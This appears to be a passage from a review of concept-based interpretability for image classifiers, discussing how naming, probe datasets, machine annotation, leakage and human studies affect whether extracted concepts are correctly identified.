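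They compared these edited pairs with other sources of contrast, again using names from GPT-4.1. Each cell gives average precision, recall and F1 in percent.

| Contrast images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 / 64.0 / 62.0 | 71.6 / 69.6 / 67.8 | 70.7 / 68.7 / 67.3 |
| Random inactive images | 70.8 / 67.5 / 65.9 | 70.3 / 69.2 / 68.4 | 72.2 / 70.6 / 69.6 |
| Real images closest to the edited encoding | 64.7 / 61.6 / 59.7 | 65.5 / 64.4 / 63.4 | 65.7 / 63.8 / 61.8 |
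| Edited pairs | 73.4 / 69.2 / 67.2 | 62.6 / 61.6 / 60.5 | 68.3 / 66.5 / 65.2 |

Edited pairs gave the best names for faces, but for tissue and satellite images they gave worse names than using no contrast. Many concepts in the face collection are local additions, such as glasses or a hat, so it is obvious what the picture would look like without them. But removing open water from a satellite image means replacing the whole image, and it is unclear what should replace it. The original and edited images then differ in many ways, and the namer can pick any of those differences.

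Poor image generation may contribute, particularly for tissue, where Meissen and colleagues used a different, publicly available generator. It seems less likely to explain the satellite images, because when they re-encoded the regenerated images, the new encodings were closer to the originals for satellite images than for faces, with an average cosine similarity of 0.844 against 0.746.

The gain on faces was small and depended on the naming model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, random contrast images gave an F1 of 66.9%, 14 points higher than with no contrast images, while edited pairs gave 64.7%. Random images also need much less compute, since the generator for the edited pairs took about three and a half days to train on four large processors.

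Most names on the face collection were mediocre. For 281 of the 512 latents, neither random images nor edited pairs produced a name with an F1 above 75%. One failure was the label "old wooden interior background", with a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43. These figures appear to be averages over "present" and "absent". If so, they are consistent with a label that was far too narrow, which GPT-4.1 found in about one in ten of the activating images and in none of the others.

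A high score does not prove that a label is right. Suppose that a component tracks its true concept with an F1 of φ, and that a wrong label and the true concept go together with probability c in both directions. Meissen and colleagues show that the wrong label then scores roughly

F1 ≈ c × φ

If a latent tracks water with an F1 of 0.95, 90% of water images contain a boat, and 90% of boat images contain water, the wrong label "boat" scores about 0.86. A correct label would get the same score on a latent that tracks its concept less accurately. Only images that contain water or a boat but not both can distinguish the two cases, and a random sample may contain few of them.

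### Names that depend on the probe dataset

No naming method can name something that its images don't show or its word list doesn't contain. De Santis and colleagues compare against a bottleneck model that gives each SAE latent the nearest word according to CLIP. For an image of a melanoma, the model listed "magnesium" and "ted" as the two concepts that contributed most. For a great grey shrike, the top five included "kramer" and "flea".

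Missing images are harder to notice because the labels still look sensible. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same model twice with different probe datasets. The model, a small convolutional network called a ResNet18, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both from the Broden collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested methods that take their concepts from an annotated list, so their results apply most directly to the naming step.

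The Network Dissection procedure labelled 123 neurons once per dataset, and 60 of them got very different labels. The numbers in brackets are overlap scores (IoU), for which the usual threshold is 0.04.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
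| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as the same or similar concepts, although "runway" and "airplane" seem to be different things that appear together. The other three neurons passed the threshold for unrelated labels. Such a neuron might respond to both concepts, or to something that neither list includes, such as a flat surface with a frame around it. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the first possibility and found that the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, but a concept that is rare in a dataset would tend to score low there anyway.

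Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicts a model's output from the concepts annotated in each image. For the same model, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. If Pascal has few annotated ice rinks, the regression can only use other concepts that correlate with the model's output.

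For the third method, TCAV, the researchers took 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined and trained one classifier per concept on each dataset. Both sets of classifiers recognised their concepts well, with average areas under the curve of 92.0% and 88.1%, where guessing would give 50%. But the average cosine similarity between the two classifiers' directions for the same concept was only about 0.08, or nearly at right angles. Two such directions can easily lead to opposite conclusions about whether a concept raises the class score.

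They suspect that the datasets' contents differ too much. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but admit that this is difficult because very few large datasets have concept annotations. Naming with a vision-language model makes the advice easier to follow, since the training images don't need labels.

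### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the model recognises the fixtures and infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by comparing how well models learn the concepts with how well they learn the classes. For the concepts, they took activations from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier for each concept. They measured success by normalised average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and adjusts for how common each concept is.

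The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use them to explain. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

One test checked whether classes are explained by the few concepts that are easy to learn. It covered ten scene classes and the five most important concepts for each according to IBD, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept directions. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

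A direction that finds screen doors so poorly is probably important for bathrooms because it detects something else, perhaps bathrooms in general. In that case the component is real, but "screen door" is the wrong name for it. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

However, the comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on a large dataset to recognise the scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on activations learned for another task. Using activations from a scene classifier made no significant difference, but that network was also trained on classes. The low scores are good evidence that these particular directions are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the model cannot recognise a bathtub.

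### How many names people can use

Readers could in principle catch bad labels by comparing them with images, but this gets harder as the list of concepts grows. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed ten images to each of 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group used example pictures of each class, and the others marked which concepts were present from a list of 8, 16 or 32. These marks determined a score for each of four classes, and the class with the highest score counted as the prediction of the model's output.

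| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures, no concepts | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The study used only images whose correct concept labels lead to the model's actual output. A participant whose marks matched the annotations would have scored 100%, so every error came from a difference between what the participant saw and what the annotators had recorded. People also disagree with each other about names. Concepts gave participants almost no advantage over plain example pictures, and took longer.

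In a second part, participants saw how the share of correctly explained predictions rises with the number of concepts, and chose the trade-off they preferred. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32. That limit is based on preference, since predictions were about equally good with 8 and 32 concepts and nobody had to work with more than 32. Developers debugging a model might well accept a longer list than these participants, who mostly knew little about machine learning.

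### Concept bottlenecks with machine annotations

In a concept bottleneck model, a neuron has the wrong name when training has made it respond to something other than the concept in its label. If a vision-language model supplies the annotations, the bottleneck model is trained to reproduce the vision-language model's mistakes.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine annotations with reference labels on three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, labelled with 42 concepts such as colours and shapes. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labelled with 39 concepts, and CUB contains images of birds labelled with 112. The annotators were CLIP, Grounding DINO, which is a detector that looks for whatever a text describes, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language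 model asked whether each concept was present. All three used the datasets' own concept lists, so a bad list cannot explain the differences. The table gives average precision and recall.

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

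The annotators do worst on the simplest pictures, which are artificial scenes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes are too unlike the photographs the annotators learned from, and doubt that the annotators fail to understand words for colours and shapes. They did not test larger models, which might do better but which developers of these bottlenecks rarely use because of the cost.

They then trained bottleneck models on the annotations. Each cell lists the F1 for the final class, the average area under the curve for the concepts, and a leakage score.

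| Source of the concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CLIP (the LF-CBM method) | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |

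On CelebA, the machine-annotated models predicted a person's recorded gender at least as well as the model with human labels, although their concepts were much worse. Accuracy on the final task is therefore weak evidence that the concepts have the right names.

Some concept scores are strange. An area under the curve of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, so 0.17 would mean that the neurons ranked the images backwards. The differences between rows are probably more trustworthy than the values. The models also use different image encoders, which affects the comparison. On Shapes3d and CelebA, the cleanest comparison is between the models using reference labels and LLaVA-Phi3, because both used a ResNet-18.

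Leakage means that a concept neuron carries information about the class that its label doesn't cover. Debole and colleagues imagine a neuron for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team in the picture, which helps to predict that the person is a man. To measure leakage, they order the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one using the neurons' values and the other the true values:

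gap(ℓ) = F1 from the neurons − F1 from the true values

The leakage score is the average of the positive gaps, scaled so that its maximum is 1. If the weakest ten concepts should barely help predict the class, yet their neurons predict it well, those neurons must contain other information about the class. LLaVA-Phi3's score of 0.99 on CelebA is close to the maximum. In the journal version of the paper, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) warn that a model with poor class predictions will show little leakage by this measure, which may explain Grounding DINO's low score on Shapes3d.

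### Random words as concept names

De Santis and colleagues showed that concept names can matter little to a model's accuracy. They trained VLG-CBM on CUB and replaced every concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". The word "bird" made the detector more likely to report a match in at least some photographs. The model still almost matched the original classifier's accuracy of 76.67%, using only one or two concepts per prediction.

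The cause is the way VLG-CBM annotates. It assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. Suppose that "bird pizza" belongs to the cardinal, and that the detector reports it in 30% of the cardinal photographs. Every other photograph counts as not having it. Then

P(cardinal | "bird pizza" is marked present) = 1

and the easiest way for a neuron to fit these annotations is to recognise cardinals. The phrase contributes nothing. A sensible phrase such as "red crest" would lead to much the same neuron, but readers would have no reason to doubt it. Annotating by class saves a lot of computation, and it is also how the developers in the earlier OWLv2 example proceeded.

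When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every image for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both random and real concepts. With few concepts per prediction, the real ones now did slightly better than the random ones, as one would hope if the names mean something.

There is another route for leakage, which does not depend on how the annotation works. Suppose that the K concept scores s are linear functions of the n activations a, so that s = Ma for some matrix M. If K is at least n and the rows of M are varied enough, there is a matrix M⁺ that undoes M, and for any class weights w

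w · a = w · (M⁺s)

The final classifier can then reconstruct the activations whatever the concepts are called. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which about n/2 concepts were enough to preserve accuracy. They therefore compare models at a fixed number of contributing concepts, which is the average number needed to account for 95% of the total contributions to a class score.

Their own method starts from the names of SAE latents, treats each name as a guess, and has GPT-4.1 annotate about 1,000 images per concept without regard to class. It then trains new neurons on those annotations so that each component fits its name. On CUB, this gave 73.70% accuracy with five contributing concepts. The method clearly beat random words with three to five concepts, but random words did about as well with ten or more.

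These results seem to conflict with the leakage score of 0.02 that Debole and colleagues give for VLG-CBM on the same birds, but the two tests measure different things. The leakage score subtracts the performance that the true concept labels can achieve. On CUB, those labels are enough to identify the species, which leaves less room for a positive gap. The test with random words makes no such subtraction, because random words carry no legitimate information.

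### Naming features that are not there

Both naming and annotation depend on the vision-language model reporting only what is in the picture. *VIGOR*, a benchmark from Chen, Li and Peng (2026), compares the part of the image that a model relied on for each concept with the region marked for that concept. It does not measure how often models report things that are not in the picture. It has 1,000 images with marked regions for 3,011 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and actions. The best average precision among 26 open models, with up to 38 billion parameters, was 31.2%, against 5.8% for random guessing. The best pointing accuracy, normally the share of cases in which the strongest evidence falls inside the region, was 38.7%.

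A model can do badly on this test while naming only things that are present. Chen and colleagues leave the detection of invented features to hallucination benchmarks such as POPE and CHAIR, which check the model's output. Their results suggest a subtler problem for annotation. If a model labels a bird as having striped wings because it has recognised the species, the annotation may be correct for every ordinary photograph, but the neuron trained on it may still learn the species.

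De Santis and colleagues provide a more direct figure, though only for GPT-4.1 and only for birds. They compared its annotations with human labels for 293 of CUB's attributes, using 25 photographs for each. When a fifth of the reference pictures were deliberately wrong, GPT-4.1 reported the attribute in 19.8% of the ordinary photographs that lacked it according to the human labels. The rate was 23.2% for photographs containing the feature from the wrong reference pictures, but the difference could be chance. Without the deliberate errors, overall accuracy was 65.9% from the name alone, 69.5% with correct reference pictures, and 74.0% when the model also saw the photographs one at a time instead of in grids of 25. For ImageNet, showing the photographs one at a time would raise the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

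Some of these errors come from the human labels. One crowd worker without special knowledge of birds labelled each attribute, and "red belly" and "rufous belly" are easy to confuse. Newer models may do better.

### What a few human annotations can repair

A common reply is that people don't have to annotate everything. Debole and colleagues suggest asking for human labels only where the machine's concepts are poor. They propose this as future work and did not test it, but simple arithmetic supports part of the claim.

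A person can find badly fitting labels much faster than they can correct the annotations of a whole bottleneck. If they look at ten random activating images and accept a label when it fits at least five, a label that fits only one in ten activating images, like the wooden interior above, would pass fewer than two times in a thousand. At two seconds per image, checking all 278 concepts in De Santis and colleagues' bird model would take about an hour and a half. Annotating 1,000 images per concept by hand, as GPT-4.1 does in their method, would take about 154 hours.

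A quick check is much less reliable when features co-occur. If 90% of water pictures contain a boat, ten random examples will all contain one 35% of the time, and the person checking will see nothing wrong with the label "boat". It is better to test the latent on pictures of water without boats and of boats on trailers. A few dozen such pictures may be more useful than thousands of random ones.

Human labels also don't prevent leakage. The CelebA bottleneck trained entirely on human labels had a leakage score of 0.41, and the neurons for "big lips" and "bald" accounted for much of it. The annotators had labelled those concepts correctly, but the training didn't stop the neurons from carrying other information.

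## Disagreement with human judgement

People may object to a component for several reasons, even when its label matches the annotations. Suppose a method reports "striped wings" for a bird classifier, and a researcher shows participants the component's top-activating images. The participants may see nothing in common among the images. They may agree that the images share something, but call it "woodpeckers". Some may answer "stripes" and others "spots". Or they may accept "striped wings" but object that it has nothing to do with the species the classifier predicted. Studies often merge these answers into a single interpretability score, although only some of them count against the extraction method.

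| What people report | Possible causes | Is it an extraction failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The images have nothing in common | The component mixes unrelated things, or it tracks a feature that people don't perceive | Yes if it mixes unrelated things, no if the feature is real |
| The images share something, but not what the label describes | An error in naming | Yes, if people's name fits the component's responses better, but only the label is wrong |
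| People give different answers | A vague word, unclear images, or a component on the border between two concepts | Not on this evidence, since there is no agreed answer to match |
| The concept is there but irrelevant to the class | The classifier relies on something unexpected, or the importance score is wrong | Not if the output depends on the concept |

Asking about each kind of disagreement separately takes little effort. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) does this for text classifiers. Participants saw the three passages that most activated a concept and a summary of the concept. They rated separately, from 1 to 5, whether the passages had a consistent meaning, whether that meaning was clear, whether it related to the task, and whether the concept was easy to understand. A concept can therefore score 5 for consistency and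 1 for relevance. The questions are less suited to catching a wrong name, because people who have just read a summary will probably look for what it describes.

### Odd-one-out tests

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people see a common property in ACE's concepts. They showed 30 participants six images at a time and asked which one was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and 15 used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Fel and colleagues ran a similar test for CRAFT with 73 volunteers, about half of whom worked in machine learning. Each question had five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class.

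| Concepts | Participants | Correct by guessing | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 30 | 17% | 99% |
| Hand-labelled (Broden) | The same 30 | 17% | 97% |
| CRAFT | 36 experts | 20% | 70% |
| CRAFT | 37 non-experts | 20% | 61% |
| CRAFT sub-concepts | The same 36 experts | 20% | 75% |
| CRAFT sub-concepts | The same 37 non-experts | 20% | 67% |

These figures don't show that ACE's concepts are more coherent than CRAFT's. The score depends on the intruder as much as on the concept. A tyre stands out among five pictures of fur, but one crop of a chain saw's engine is harder to spot among five crops of its blade. ACE's test was also so easy that the hand-labelled concepts scored 97%, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. CRAFT's test was harder but had no hand-labelled concepts for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from incoherent concepts and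 how many from intruders that looked similar. (The improvement from sub-concepts was statistically significant only for the non-experts.)

An odd-one-out test also can't show that the model learned anything. The colour groups that CRAFT found in a network with random weights would pass, because participants could easily pick out a blue crop among four orange ones.

ACE sometimes produces incoherent concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute these to errors in segmentation or clustering, or possibly to differences between what is similar to the network and what is similar to people. They describe such concepts as rare and found none among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes they studied.

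### Asking people for a name

In a second experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants two sets of four segments, one from an ACE concept and the other picked at random from the same class. Participants chose the ACE concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

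Ghorbani and colleagues take this to mean that the concepts have consistent meanings for different people, but the participants agreed less closely than that suggests. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". All 27 had plainly seen the same thing in the pictures, but someone using the first pair of names would expect the component to respond to a photograph of a person's back, and someone using the second would not. The experiment didn't include such a photograph or otherwise test which name fitted the component better, so it can't rule out that the component responds only to faces and that the majority chose the worse name.

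People's words can also be coarser than the model's distinctions. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, all with similarly high importance scores. To a person these are duplicates that would be tidier as a single "ocean" concept. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently. If it does, merging the concepts would remove a correct distinction because people found it unnecessary.

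### Concepts that people call irrelevant

ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball", although people recognise jerseys at once and consider them irrelevant. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether a class's important concepts were enough for the classifier to recognise the class. They pasted pieces of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background, making 100 such pictures for each class. The classifier assigned more than 80% of these pictures to the right class for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right about 0.1% of the time.

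Jerseys seemed to be enough for the classifier to predict "basketball", as zebra skin was for "zebra". Someone who calls jerseys irrelevant is objecting to the classifier rather than to the extraction method, as with the faces in the tench photographs.

### Recognising a concept and predicting its responses

Someone who recognises a concept has named what a few pictures have in common. To predict when the component will respond, they also need to know which pictures with that property don't activate it, and which pictures without the property do.

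The "striped wings" component from the earlier bird example responds to 120 of the 200 birds with striped wings. Its six top-activating images could all show striped wings, and every participant could name it "striped wings". If the participants then used that name to predict which of the 200 birds the component responds to, they would be wrong about 80 of them. Odd-one-out and naming tests on the top-activating images would not reveal this error, because those 80 birds never appear in the tests.

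Fel and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier's decision rather than a component's response, using a test design from earlier work by Colin, Fel and colleagues. Participants see five images, each with the model's prediction and an explanation of it. They then predict the model's output for seven new images without explanations, and the cycle runs three times. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

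In the first of three settings, a classifier that told huskies from wolves had a bias for participants to discover. In the second, the classifier sorted leaves by features that untrained people find hard to see. In the third, the model made complicated mistakes in telling kit foxes from red foxes. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions, with utility in brackets.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
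|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap method in each setting | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, with the location of each concept | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

Fel and colleagues claim a significant improvement in two of the three settings. The gain on huskies and wolves is large by any standard. On leaves, CRAFT was only about one percentage point better than the best heatmap, and without locations it was no better at all. On foxes, people who had seen CRAFT's concepts did hardly better than a coin toss, and worse than people who had seen no explanation. The groups were small, with 22 to 32 participants for each concept method, so the drop may be partly chance. (For huskies and wolves, the three groups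 that Fel and colleagues list add up to 76 people, but they give the total as 84.)

The fox result could mean that participants didn't understand the concepts, or that they understood them but the concepts didn't determine the classifier's decision. A high score is also ambiguous, because participants might learn to predict the class from one obvious concept and ignore the rest of the list. To test a single component, a researcher would have to show people its label and some new images and ask which images activate it. Meissen and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and researchers could also run it with people.

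### When people do the searching

Using people as the standard for extracted concepts raises the question of how well they find concepts themselves. Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ESCAPE* with an interactive tool for finding the causes of a classifier's mistakes. They trained a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs after removing some images so that five features were linked to one of the two animals. The 22 participants all had experience in machine learning or statistics. Half used the full tool, and half used a plain version with only a table of errors and a list of images. Neither group got a list of concepts to choose from.

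| Planted link | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Cage and cat | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass and dog | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person and dog | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object and cat | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue and dog | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39. In the table, the ESCAPE group found 22 of 55 possible links, which gives nearly the same recall (0.40), while the group using the plain version found 8 of 55 (0.15). So people were usually right about the concepts they named, but they missed more than half of those the researchers had planted, even with a tool built for the purpose.

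Judging a finished list is a different and probably easier task, so these figures don't give an error rate for it. They also measure participants' answers against the links that the researchers planted in the data, which may differ from what the classifier used. The two links that participants almost never found were the weakest, and the classifier may not have relied on them much. Participants also explored 26 different concepts, including triangular ears and visible tongues, and some of those outside the planted five may have influenced the classifier.

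An interview with two experts gives a clearer case of a person recognising a concept but misjudging its extent. One of them noticed that dogs misclassified as cats were often in cages and suspected a link between cages and cats. He was right, since this was one of the planted links. But the images most strongly associated with the cage concept also showed tiles, leashes, walls and floor rugs, most of them with stripes or a grid, so the pattern in the classifier was broader than the cages he had noticed.

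Ahn and colleagues noticed that participants relied on common sense, for example that cats live indoors and may well be in a cage. They suggest filtering out false concepts that depart too far from common sense. The filter would work for grass and dogs, but it would also delete basketball jerseys and any other concept listed because the classifier behaves unexpectedly.

### Comparing the dimensions behind similarity judgements

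Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave people and a network the same task and extracted concepts from both in the same way, whereas the studies above ask people about a method's concepts. The task was to pick the odd one out of three images of objects. For people, they used 4.7 million existing judgements on 1,854 images. The network was VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier that is still common in research on human vision. For each of 20 million sets of three images, they found the two most similar images, using inner products of the activations just before the output, and recorded the third as the network's choice.

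They then fitted a table to each set of choices, with a row for each image and a column for each dimension. The entries could not be negative and most had to be near zero, much as in CRAFT and SAEs. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Twelve participants named the network's dimensions from grids of 30 images, which included weaker examples as well as the strongest.

Most of the network's dimensions looked sensible, with names such as "round", "green" and "food-related". Two raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people classed 7.35% of the human dimensions and 8.57% of the network's as unclear, which is 5 of 68 and 6 of 70. Three further checks also supported the names:

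- Heatmaps highlighted the expected parts of the images.
- Pictures that a generator made to maximise a dimension had the property in its name.
- Edited images, such as a white toilet turned black, mostly changed the dimensions as expected.

The similarities between objects in the human table and those in the network's table had a correlation of only 0.55. When Mahner and colleagues matched individual dimensions, the best pairs correlated at about 0.80 and the rest were lower. In one well-matched pair, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and natural objects that are not animals. A dimension for string similarly included other objects that were perhaps just thin and curved.

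Anyone shown the images that score highest on the network's dimension would call it "animal", but that name would fail on a photograph of an empty cage. Heatmaps and generated pictures didn't reveal this because they concern images on which the dimension is already high. Finding the mismatch required comparing the two dimensions over many images, including those where they differed.

The extraction could still be the cause. ImageNet has several hundred classes of animals, so VGG-16 can almost certainly distinguish an animal from a cage. The dimension that looks like "animal" may be a poor summary of what the network encodes about animals, because the procedure fitted 20 million choices with few dimensions. A linear probe for animals at the same layer would help to settle this.

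Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or what people know about it, whereas many of VGG-16's concerned its appearance or a mixture of appearance and meaning. This broader difference is harder to attribute to a single poor dimension. The four other networks that Mahner and colleagues tested showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from captions. People and VGG-16 also often made the same choice for different reasons, so agreement on the answers is weak evidence that they rely on the same concepts.

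### How far people agree with each other

Human judgement can serve as a standard only to the extent that people agree, and the share of answers on which two people agree can exaggerate how much they do. Suppose two annotators check 100 bird photographs for a rare feature. Both mark it as present in 5 photographs and absent from 85, and each marks it as present in 5 others where the other annotator does not. They agree on 90% of the photographs, but only on 5 of the 15 in which at least one of them marked the feature as present.

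Each of them marked the feature in 10% of the photographs. Two people who marked 10% at random would both say "present" 1% of the time and both say "absent" 81% of the time, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

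A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 90% agreement can give a much higher kappa when the feature is common than when it is rare.

| | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both say present | 5 | 45 |
| Both say absent | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
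| F1 of one annotator against the other | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A component that copied the first annotator on every photograph would have an F1 of only 0.50 for the rare feature in the last row when scored against the second annotator's labels. A researcher who required an F1 of at least 0.7 would report the concept as missed, even though the component did as well as a person. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, because two annotators can make the same mistake.

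Mahner and colleagues report that their two raters agreed on 90% of the dimensions when asked whether each reflected one concept, several concepts or no interpretable concept. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, could be much lower. If both raters had put 90% of the dimensions under "one concept" and split the rest equally between the other two answers, kappa would be about 0.46.

The CUB bird labels are also noisy, and they cannot be used to measure agreement between annotators because only one person judged each attribute in each photograph. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), who introduced concept bottleneck models, reduced the noise by majority vote: if most photographs of a species were labelled with an attribute, they gave it to every photograph of that species. They also dropped attributes that applied to few species, which left 112 of the original 312.

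The vote removes careless errors, but it also removes real differences between birds of the same species. Male cardinals are bright red and females are mostly brown. If 40 of 60 cardinal photographs show males, the vote labels all 60 as red. A component that responds to exactly the 40 red birds then has a recall of 0.67, because the 20 brown birds it correctly ignores count as misses. A component that detects cardinals but encodes nothing about colour would score perfectly. The cleaned labels therefore favour concept neurons that encode the species, which is the leakage problem from the previous section.

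Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, questioned the assumption that people are always certain and correct about concepts. They collected new labels for CUB in which people expressed how sure they were, and studied what happens when uncertain people correct a concept-based model's predictions. Models handled such corrections poorly, though training on uncertain labels helped in some cases. These labels can also show which photographs to leave out when checking extracted concepts. If people are evenly divided over whether a half-hidden belly is red, the component's response to that photograph shouldn't count for or against it. Leaving such photographs out makes the test easier, however, and in the rare-feature example it would leave only five positive cases.

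### Whether people should be the standard

Some researchers hold that a concept people reject is a failure even if the model uses it, because explanations are meant to be understood. Ghorbani and colleagues want concepts to be meaningful to people, among other properties. Others argue that models use real features that people don't perceive, so a method that returns only recognisable concepts must miss some of them.

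The best-known evidence for such features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photographs very slightly so that a trained classifier assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. But a new classifier trained on these photographs did well above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that people can't see but that help to recognise real cats.

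A hypothetical bird classifier shows how an extraction method and human judges can disagree while each gets something right. The classifier answers "woodpecker" only when it detects both striped wings and a plumage pattern too fine for people to notice. Each feature appears in half of 1,000 photographs, independently of the other, so the classifier answers "woodpecker" for 250 of them. The extraction method finds both features, but people see nothing in common among the images for the fine pattern.

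| List of concepts | What a reader will predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| "Striped wings" only | "Woodpecker" for all 500 striped birds | 750 of 1,000 |
| "Striped wings" and an unnamed component | The reader knows that only half of the striped birds qualify, but can't see which | 750 of 1,000 |
| The same list, with the component's value shown for each image | "Woodpecker" when both are present | 1,000 of 1,000 |

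The people who reject the unnamed component have a reason to, since it would not improve the score in a test like CRAFT's, where people see only the new image. But without it, the list suggests that striped wings are sufficient, and the reader can't tell why half of the striped birds get another answer. By the output standard, the shorter list has a missed concept. The unnamed component would also help a developer trying to fix the classifier, who could at least measure its effect and find the images on which it is active.

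A plausible but wrong name is worse than no name. If the top-activating images for a component that responds to a fine pattern happen to show dark birds, a naming method might call the component "dark plumage". People would recognise the concept and rate it highly, but the name would be wrong. A developer who selects concepts by human approval alone will tend to keep such names and discard components left unnamed.

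The argument for features that people can't see can also be abused, because a component made of noise looks the same to participants. An unrecognisable component should therefore have to pass the earlier tests for spurious concepts, including erasure, a new random seed and comparison with a random dictionary. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that features people can't see exist, but it is no evidence that any particular component is one of them.

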